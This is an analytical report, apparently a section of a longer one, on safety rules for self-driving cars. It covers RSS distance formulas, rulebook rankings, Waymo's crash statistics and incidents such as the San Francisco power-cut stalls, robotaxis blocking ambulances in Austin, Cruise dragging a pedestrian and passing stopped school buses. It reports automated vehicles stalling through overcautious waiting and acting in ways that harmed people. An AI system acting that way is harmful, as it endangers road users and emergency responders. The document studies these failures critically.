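The same traffic produces between 20 and 902 violations. Much of the increase at a response time of two seconds comes from the required sideways distance. This distance is calculated as if both cars accelerate towards each other for the whole response time, so the original values require 24 m, or about six lane widths, between two cars that are both staying in their lanes. Two seconds is a cautious allowance for a human driver following another car, but in the sideways formula it makes nearly every neighbouring car count as dangerous.

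*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* avoids the more extreme values. It uses highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and sets the follower's braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches the German rule of thumb. At 100 km/h, the formula gives about 48 m and the rule of thumb 50 m. The paper still reports 99,656 pairs of vehicles that were too close at some point. A pair counted even if it was too close for only an instant, so the figure doesn't measure the share of driving time that vehicles spent too close. But it suggests that unrealistic parameters are not the only reason people break RSS, since the RSS distance here is close to what German drivers learn.

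### What a harmless violation means

Almost all these violations ended without a crash. The rules may be too strict, or drivers may be taking a risk that rarely leads to a crash because the car ahead rarely brakes as hard as it can.

The safe-distance formula can help separate the two. At 25 m/s with the original values above, it requires 78 m. If both cars brake equally hard and the follower does not accelerate first, the stopping distances cancel out, and the follower needs only the distance it travels before it reacts, which is 25 m for a driver who takes one second. A driver who follows at 40 m therefore breaks RSS but could still stop behind a leader that brakes suddenly. At 15 m, the same braking by a leader at 8 m/s² would lead to a collision about 2.4 seconds later at a relative speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h), although the driver may have followed at that distance for years without incident.

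Recording only whether a driver broke the rule puts these two drivers in the same category. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) also considers duration. It calls a lane change risky when the gap stays below the RSS distance for a long time, and treats a slight shortfall at the end of a manoeuvre as not dangerous. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measure how closely drivers in Waymo's published recordings keep to rules on distance and speed, not only whether they do. This is more informative here because a driver at 40 m and one at 15 m get different scores.

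Accident data support the view that some of the risk of following closely is real. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, began the study reported in *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because crashes caused by short following distances were increasing. A designer therefore cannot treat common human behaviour as safe just because it usually ends well. But if the designer adopts the strictest values, other drivers, who do not keep such distances, will move into the space. Intel's software library for RSS leaves the choice of values open, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes its own values as suggestions open for discussion.

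During the lane change in the CommonRoad recording, the human driver drove on with a gap that was too short by the monitor's values. A controller that applied the formula exactly would have braked at 4 m/s² or more, with vehicles behind it, because the gap was a few centimetres or metres too short.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Most of the evidence on real outcomes comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under a Standing General Order. Waymo uses its reports and mileage to calculate crash rates, which it compares with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

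Waymo reports about 271 million miles driven without a human driver in five US urban areas through June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. It also reports 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, an 82% reduction.

The actual numbers follow from these figures, within rounding:

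| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's rate per million miles | Reduction, with a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 0.01 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment | about 435 | about 78 | 0.29 | 82% (78 to 86%) |

The rates are accurate only if the comparison uses all 271 million miles. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count, with the estimate for human drivers taken as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. That estimate could be wrong if, for example, Waymo's cars use easier streets or drive at safer times than Waymo's adjustments allow for. But such an error would have to be very large to explain a difference of this size.

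Earlier studies of Waymo also found fewer crashes or insurance claims than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. In that study, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

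By 2025 Kusano and colleagues had data from 56.7 million miles, enough to separate crashes into eleven types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* cites reductions of 96% for intersection crashes, 92% for crashes with pedestrians, and 82% for those with cyclists and motorcyclists.

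Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* argues that having tested the most miles is not enough to ensure safety. That is still true if the target is to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, since 271 million miles is less than 1% of the thirty billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated would be needed. But a company needs far fewer miles to show only that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and Waymo appears to have enough.

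The figures also suggest that Waymo's cars avoid many crashes that would have been another driver's fault. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. In a typical two-car crash only one driver is at fault, so a car that never caused a crash but was hit as often as any other would be in about half as many two-car crashes as an average car, and would cause no single-vehicle crashes. This would produce the overall reduction of 82% only if single-vehicle crashes made up nearly two-thirds of the human total, which is unlikely on city streets. RSS's rule on evasive manoeuvres covers some crashes that others would cause, but the central guarantee of RSS is only that the car will not be to blame.

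### Vehicles struck from behind

The safe-distance rule makes the following driver responsible for a rear-end crash, so a car that obeys RSS can be hit from behind repeatedly without breaking a rule. The rate at which driverless cars are struck from behind is therefore a better test of the rules than the overall crash rate, though it is easy to misread.

Many reported crashes involve very minor contact. In an earlier edition of its figures, Waymo states that the change in speed was less than 1 mph in 45% of its reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. People seldom report such bumps, and Waymo says it cannot yet reliably estimate how often human drivers have them. There is therefore no reliable human figure to compare with a count of every time a driverless car was touched from behind.

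A high share of rear-end crashes can also be misleading. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 crashes, of which 30 are at intersections, 20 involve being struck from behind and 50 are of other kinds. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has 96% fewer intersection crashes, 50% fewer rear-end strikes and 80% fewer crashes of other kinds. Rear-end strikes then make up 10 of about 21 crashes, so their share has risen from 20% to 47% although their number has halved. These figures are invented, apart from the 96%, but any type of crash that falls by a smaller percentage than the total will make up a larger share.

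*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares shares of this kind. It covers driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 for every company that files federal reports, including companies that publish no mileage, but it cannot measure crash rates. It also uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that normally treats drivers hit by others as a random sample of traffic. This assumption is doubtful for rear-end crashes. If driverless cars brake in a way that makes others hit them, their share of struck vehicles will exceed their share of traffic. The method would then overestimate how much they drive and underestimate how often they cause crashes.

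An automated car can also be hit in a crash that it didn't cause but could have avoided. Suppose it is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a human driver follows 15 m behind, who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 5 m/s (19 km/h), but if it brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below about 10 m. With the earlier sample values, RSS permits the harder braking, and the follower was too close. The harder braking may still be right if a child has run into the road. But if the car has mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle, the crash was avoidable, even though the driver behind is still at fault.

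Real cars could plausibly be hit this way. Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme, warns that mismatched decisions about braking and accelerating between an automated car and a human follower can lead to rear-end near-crashes. The liability claims in the insurance study would probably not include such crashes, because a driver who runs into the back of a taxi usually has no good claim against its operator. Waymo's injury and airbag counts ignore fault, so they would include these crashes when they were severe enough. Any harm from abrupt braking has therefore not been enough to cancel the large advantage of Waymo's cars in severe crashes overall.

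None of these figures can show whether obeying a rule set caused or prevented a crash. A federal report records where a crash happened, how fast the vehicles were going and what damage followed, but not the conditions the planner had to satisfy. Waymo's results reflect the whole system, including sensors, maps, planner and remote staff, and they do not show that the planner follows RSS. They also cover different traffic from the recordings. Waymo's edition with data to December 2025 compares the company's cars with human drivers on surface streets, which excludes the motorways where researchers have mostly tested RSS.

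A company could get closer to an answer with its own logs. It could run a monitor like that of Hekmatnejad and colleagues over the seconds before each crash to check whether the car followed the rules. It could then simulate the same seconds with gentler braking or an earlier lane change. If the real car had followed the rules and the simulated car avoided the crash, the rules would have permitted a crash that better driving could have prevented. To learn whether the rules caused the crash, the company would also need to know what the planner would have done without them.

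## Incidents on public roads in which rule-following did not prevent harm

Companies seldom publish the logs needed to check which rule a car was following and whether following it helped. But for a few incidents, investigators, public hearings and company filings have supplied enough detail to examine both questions. The planners' full rule sets are not public, so the cars can be judged only against traffic law and what each company says its cars are designed to do.

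### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the day, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

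The trouble came from a precaution that Waymo added to this rule early in its deployment. At some dark signals, a car sends Waymo's remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits in place until they answer. Waymo says the check had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the state's utilities commission. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

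Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve it after the rest, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

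Beyond the congestion, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders had to move but declines to speculate about the wider effect on responders. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

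The precaution delays a single car only briefly, but all the cars in a fleet depend on the same remote staff. In an invented example, 800 cars share 20 agents, who each answer one request a minute. If each moving car asks for help once an hour on average, the fleet sends about 13 requests a minute and the agents keep up. During a power cut, cars following the same cautious rule might each ask every 15 minutes, and 800 moving cars would then send 53 requests a minute. The queue would grow until only 300 cars were still moving, because 300 cars send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. The other 500 would stand in the road, each waiting about 25 minutes.

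Real streets make this worse, because a waiting car blocks others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stationary robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which Smith thinks may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Pairwise responsibility has the same limitation, because a car's duties to its neighbours don't depend on how many other cars are already waiting.

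Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests instead. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer whose work on braking assumptions appears above, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is a fair description of the company's slow reaction, but there was also a gap in the specification. A car could wait for confirmation in a live lane with no time limit, and standing still broke none of the rules about distance. (It may well have broken ordinary laws against obstructing a junction.)

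A time limit on the wait for an answer would not have been enough by itself. The car requests guidance when it cannot determine whether to cross, so when the limit expires, it must either cross without an answer or stop somewhere out of the way. It can stop out of the way only if it sends the request before it reaches the line.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without requesting help. Its staff also receive an alert when requests about dark signals surge. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they do not limit the wait when something else makes hundreds of cars request help at once. Heavy traffic can also strand many cars together. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed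 towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. According to the Austin Chronicle, city officials told council members in April that the first emergency call came at 1:58 am. They said that about eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which then took another route.

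Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A bystander's video shows the car stopped across the street and inching forward until a police officer intervenes. In Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026), police officials said the officer drove the car away himself, which took a few minutes. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The head of the ambulance service said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds of the call and that he did not believe the blockage affected any patient.

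The Waymo car almost certainly failed to yield under Texas law, which, like the Virginia law discussed earlier, requires drivers to pull over and stop for an approaching emergency vehicle. The car stopped but did not pull over. A car stopped across the road still satisfies RSS, and it would also satisfy a formula that required it to stop for sirens without specifying where.

If Waymo's account is right, the car failed while it was trying to comply. Nobody has published why it hesitated halfway through the turn. People and vehicles may have been close on both sides, in which case the RSS distance rule would have kept the car in place while the duty to yield required it to move. A car already across the road in that situation cannot satisfy both rules. The specification would need a precondition for starting the turn, like those in goal-aware RSS, so that the car begins a U-turn near an emergency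 only if it can finish or back out.

A few minutes later, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances queuing behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on. The traffic light went through several cycles while they tried, so red lights cannot fully explain why the cars stayed. The cars left after the responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. An Austin police lieutenant said that automated vehicles comply with signals more than with officers. An officer's directions legally override the signal, so a car that ignores them breaks the law even if its own rules don't cover hand signals.

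Austin also expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. This avoids situations that are difficult for the controller to handle, but it works only if someone sets up the exclusion zone promptly. Ambulance officials said that Waymo's zone was much smaller than that. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reports that a council member, Paige Ellis, said the zone took about half an hour to take effect. Waymo replied that it had set up an initial zone as soon as the city told it of an incident, and had expanded it as the scale became clear.

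In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck once the hose filled with water. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of emergency crews, as DeLatte (2026) describes in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*.

On 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA did not name any company or give the number of incidents in the letter. It rejected the excuse that emergencies are rare edge cases and asked developers to present their solutions by the end of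 the month.

NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a safety-engineering term for a system that works as intended but whose design is inadequate. The design may lack an adequate rule, as when a car recognises an ambulance and stops in front of it, or the sensors and software may be too weak to follow the rule, as when a car does not recognise a flare. NHTSA did not separate the two in its letter, so the letter is only partial evidence that the rules themselves are inadequate.

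An incident in Austin on 14 September may also belong here. AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' website, describes a standoff between an empty Waymo car and a fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway. The account relies on a hotel guest's video, and neither the fire department nor Waymo appears to have confirmed it. If the two vehicles were facing each other, RSS would have allowed the car to reverse but not required it to, as in the narrow car park aisle.

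### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her along the road, whereas the cars in the other San Francisco and Austin incidents did harm by staying where they were.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes of the crash and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024) combined their findings into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Cruise paid for Exponent's work, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light.

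| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the far crosswalk against the signal, while the Cruise car accelerates away from the traffic light |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; the car is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
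| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule that led to the dragging. After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it stationary, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact, so it tried to pull over.

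According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's. The car stopped only because resistance from the trapped woman's body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

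Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car responded as its rules prescribed to the collision it had inferred. Those rules relied on the assumption that the car would correctly identify what it had hit, and they let it move again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. Remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait would probably have prevented it from dragging the pedestrian.

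Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, which the industry defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available. That definition would have allowed the car to stay in its lane with the woman beneath it, but the car moved to find a better place to stop. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to criticism of earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. Smith cites the jams in San Francisco as evidence that the definition should include a minimum standard. A standard that simply favoured leaving the traffic lane would have prevented some of those jams, but it would not have helped this pedestrian.

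The car may not have followed the rules before the impact. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. California law requires drivers to reduce speed when approaching someone in a crosswalk. Exponent also found that the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane. It sent the brake command about half a second after she re-entered, close to the response time in the earlier RSS examples, but the brakes had hardly taken effect by impact.

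Cruise updated its software so that the car would have stayed still in this situation, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. Other companies' cars may have the same problem. In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled away and killed a cat that had been underneath it for several seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

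### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car driving within the posted speed limit hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 am, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of a primary school and was empty. It turned left and drove north past five cars queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth car and ran into the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

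*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. The car was travelling at 17 mph, and the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone. The car could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration, so the published facts are consistent with compliance with both limits but do not prove it.

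Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. By the company's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the fast braking made the impact much less severe. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to police, she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

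Waymo's comparison, however, starts both drivers in the same situation, presumably at the same speed. It leaves out a driver who slows down beforehand on seeing a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. If the car braked at 8 m/s² after half a second, Waymo's figures imply that it had about 7 m in which to react and brake. At 15 mph it would have stopped in a little over 6 m. Other braking rates and response times give much the same answer, because a car that has slowed from 17 to 6 mph has lost most of its energy. If the 15 mph zone had been 40 feet longer and the car had kept to the limit, it would probably not have reached her.

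Even so, 15 mph can be too fast near a school, as the earlier calculation showed for a hidden child who steps out much closer to the car. The danger was the same on both sides of the boundary, so the posted limit had little to do with it. Traffic law also generally requires drivers to go slower than the limit when conditions call for it. A specification that includes the limits but not this broader duty omits the rule that mattered in this incident.

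NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency says it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the presence of children. Compliance with speed limits is only one of the points it lists. When the NTSB published its preliminary findings on 3 March, it had not determined a probable cause, and neither agency had found the car at fault or cleared it.

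### Passing stopped school buses

In some of the best-known incidents with Waymo cars, the cars broke a clear rule, so these incidents are not evidence that rules are insufficient. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, other vehicles must stop. The school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had passed stopped buses there 19 times that school year by November 2025. In one case a pupil was still in the road. Waymo recalled its software in December, and its recall filing reported no collisions.

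The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

The NTSB's preliminary findings on one violation show how a car can break a rule its designers included. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked its remote staff whether the bus had active signals. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

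Remote confirmation, which was too slow during the power cut, produced a wrong answer here. Waymo needed better recognition of the bus's signals or more reliable remote agents, and no additional traffic rule would have corrected the error. Office of Senator Markey (2026) found that companies' standards and qualifications for these agents vary widely. Even a proof that the car always stops for a bus with active signals would depend on the car or an agent detecting those signals correctly.

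### How common such incidents are

| Case | Rule at issue | Did the car comply? | Harm | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, power cut | Treat dark signals as four-way stops and wait for confirmation if unsure | Yes with the company's design; possibly not with laws on obstruction | Congestion; an ambulance and fire crews delayed | A limit on waiting that allows for the rest of the fleet |
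| Austin, Nueces Street | Make way for emergency vehicles | Almost certainly not | One ambulance blocked; no known effect on patients | Possibly a condition on starting a U-turn |
| Austin, Sixth and Guadalupe | Follow officers' directions | No | Ambulances held up | The ability to follow hand signals |
| Austin, fire engine (unconfirmed) | Make way for emergency vehicles | Unclear | Fire engine delayed | Possibly a duty to reverse |
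| San Francisco, Cruise | Pull over after some collisions | Yes, for the collision it had inferred; doubtful before the impact | Pedestrian dragged about 20 feet | A check for people before moving |
| Santa Monica | Keep to the speed limit | Yes where it crashed; not established for the 15 mph zone | Minor injuries to a child | A duty to slow down for likely hazards |
| Austin, school buses | Stop for a bus with active signals | No | No collisions reported in the recall filing | Reliable detection; the rule was clear |

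These cases cannot show how often such incidents happen, because they became known only when somebody was hurt, filmed the car or complained. By March 2026, Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents with Waymo cars since July 2024, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Waymo had driven more than six million miles there, or about 35,000 miles per reported incident. But the city does not verify the reports, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Cities also do not keep a similar list of human drivers who hesitate in front of an ambulance, so there is no human rate to compare.

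Journalists have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found hundreds of alleged incidents, which Waymo described as a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Both descriptions can be true, and Waymo's crash rates do not settle the matter because they exclude incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance. At the hearing on the power cut, Waymo would not disclose how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator.

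Cruise estimated that its post-collision fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. A small fleet might never encounter such a fault, but over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven, a fault this rare would occur about 3 to 27 times. A per-mile average is less informative about the power cut, because the 1,593 stops happened within eleven hours in one part of one city. Hardly anyone would have noticed them if they had been spread over a year.

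## Ranking the rules and weighing risk

If a car must merge within 30 seconds and no gap in traffic is long enough to keep the safe distances, it will break either the deadline or the distance rule. A list of plain requirements can't guide the choice, because every option violates something and a slight violation counts the same as a serious one. One remedy is to rank the rules in advance and score how badly a trajectory breaks each rule.

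### Scores and priorities

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) call such a ranked set a rulebook in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and say that its cars used rulebooks. Each rule is a function that scores a complete outcome, including what all other road users did. A score of zero means the outcome complies, and a higher score means a worse violation.

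The designer chooses a scale for scoring violations of each rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. They advise against a score of only 0 or 1, because once the car had to exceed the limit, the rule would no longer restrain its speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can. In the deontic version of RSS, by contrast, the duty to prevent a collision lapses once the collision is unavoidable.

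The designer also ranks the rules by priority. Two rules can have different ranks, share a rank, or have no ranking relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it scores better. When all the rules are ranked with no ties, the better outcome is the one that scores better on the highest-priority rule where the two differ.

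Censi and colleagues illustrate an incomplete ranking with a car that meets an obstacle. The car can stop, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If the designer ranks being blocked as the worst violation but does not rank clearance against lane-keeping, both ways of passing are better than stopping. Neither is better than the other, so a manufacturer may choose between them. In a planning experiment with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, the car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane when lane-keeping did.

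A rulebook never leaves the car without a permitted move, because there is always at least one option that no other option beats. This removes one way a rule set can fall short. But the controller must now find an unbeaten option, and the rulebook is sufficient only if every such option is acceptable.

### A van beside a solid line

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid line that the car may not cross. The oncoming lane is empty. The rulebook has four rules, covering collisions, clearance, the line and progress, and the scores below appear in that order. The line score is the share of the car's width that crosses the line. The progress score is the delay in minutes, capped at 1.

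- Waiting scores (0, 0, 0, 1).
- Passing scores (0, 0, 0.8, 0.1), because most of the car crosses the line and it loses six seconds.

If the line rule ranks above progress, the car waits behind the van. Waiting and passing tie on collision and clearance, and waiting scores better on the line rule (0 against 0.8), so the progress scores are never compared. If the van stays parked all night, the car waits all night. Rescaling the line score would not help, since even 0.01 is worse than 0.

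With progress ranked above the line, the car passes the van. Suppose it then comes up behind a cyclist who will turn off shortly, and following the cyclist would delay it by two seconds. Following the cyclist scores (0, 0, 0, 0.03) and overtaking across the line scores (0, 0, 0.4, 0). Because progress still ranks above the line, the car crosses a solid line to save two seconds. No order of these four rules gives a sensible result in both cases, because passing the van requires progress to rank above the line and staying behind the cyclist requires the reverse.

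A threshold can separate the two cases. Suppose the progress rule still ranks above the rule against crossing the line, but counts only delay beyond 30 seconds. Behind the cyclist, both options now score zero on progress, so the line rule determines the choice and the car follows. Behind the van, waiting scores 0.5 on progress and passing scores 0, so the car passes. The delay must include time already spent waiting, because a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead would otherwise never reach the threshold.

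Even with the threshold, the car would treat a queue like a parked van. At a 40-second red light, it would pull out across the line and drive past every vehicle in front of it. To prevent this, the designer needs a condition, such as counting delay only behind a vehicle that is not itself waiting in traffic.

| Specification | Parked van | Cyclist, two seconds' delay | Queue at a long red light |
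|---|---|---|---|
| Line above progress | Waits indefinitely | Follows | Waits |
| Progress above line | Passes | Crosses the line | Passes the queue |
| Progress above line, after 30 seconds | Passes | Follows | Passes the queue |
| The same, but not behind waiting traffic | Passes | Follows | Waits |

The last row gives the right answer in all three cases, but largely because the designer wrote an exception for one of them. The car must also be able to tell a parked van from one in a queue.

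### Relaxing constraints in order of priority

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses a ranking of the rules directly in a controller. The controller computes the smoothest steering and acceleration that keep the car near the middle of its lane and close to a desired speed, subject to the rules.

It enforces each rule through a control barrier function, a quantity b that is positive while the rule holds, such as the distance to a pedestrian minus the required clearance. In the simplest version, the controller must satisfy

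db/dt ≥ −k·b

where k is a positive constant. If k is 0.5 per second and the car has 5 m to spare, it may use up that margin at no more than 2.5 m/s. With 1 m to spare, the limit is 0.5 m/s. The permitted rate reaches zero when the margin does, so the car never breaks the rule. Because steering and acceleration affect distance only indirectly, Xiao and colleagues apply the same idea to successive rates of change. At each time step, the result is a small optimisation problem that a computer usually solves in under a hundredth of a second.

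Sometimes the car cannot satisfy all the rules at once, so the problem has no solution. The controller then relaxes rules, starting with the least important. The car may fall short of a relaxed rule, but the shortfall adds to the objective that the controller minimises. With three priority levels, numbered upwards from the least important, the controller first tries to keep every rule. It then relaxes level 1, then level 2, then both, and relaxes level 3 only if all of these fail. It stops at the first combination that works. The number of combinations doubles with each level, so a dozen levels would give 4,096.

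Xiao and colleagues computed three scenarios with eight rules. Minimum speed ranked lowest, lane-keeping and comfort came next, and clearance from pedestrians ranked highest. In one scenario, the car approaches a parked vehicle that someone has just got out of. If only the minimum speed rule is relaxed, the car stops behind the parked vehicle, which satisfies the ranking by the paper's definition.

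The same problem arises with the van. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping might not be desirable, so they relax lane-keeping as well, and the car drives round the van. Its violation scores are 0.058 for lane-keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. By their own ranking this is worse than stopping, because it breaks a more important rule. They got the better driving by overriding the ranking by hand, which a controller on the road could not do.

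Xiao and colleagues also use the ranking to judge trajectories proposed by others. A trajectory fails if the controller can find a better one. In one scenario, a hand-drawn trajectory broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a score of 0.682, but failed because the controller found one with a lower score, 0.539. The researchers acknowledge that a test this strict could fail too many trajectories that are only slightly worse than the best, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

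### Planning for the least violation

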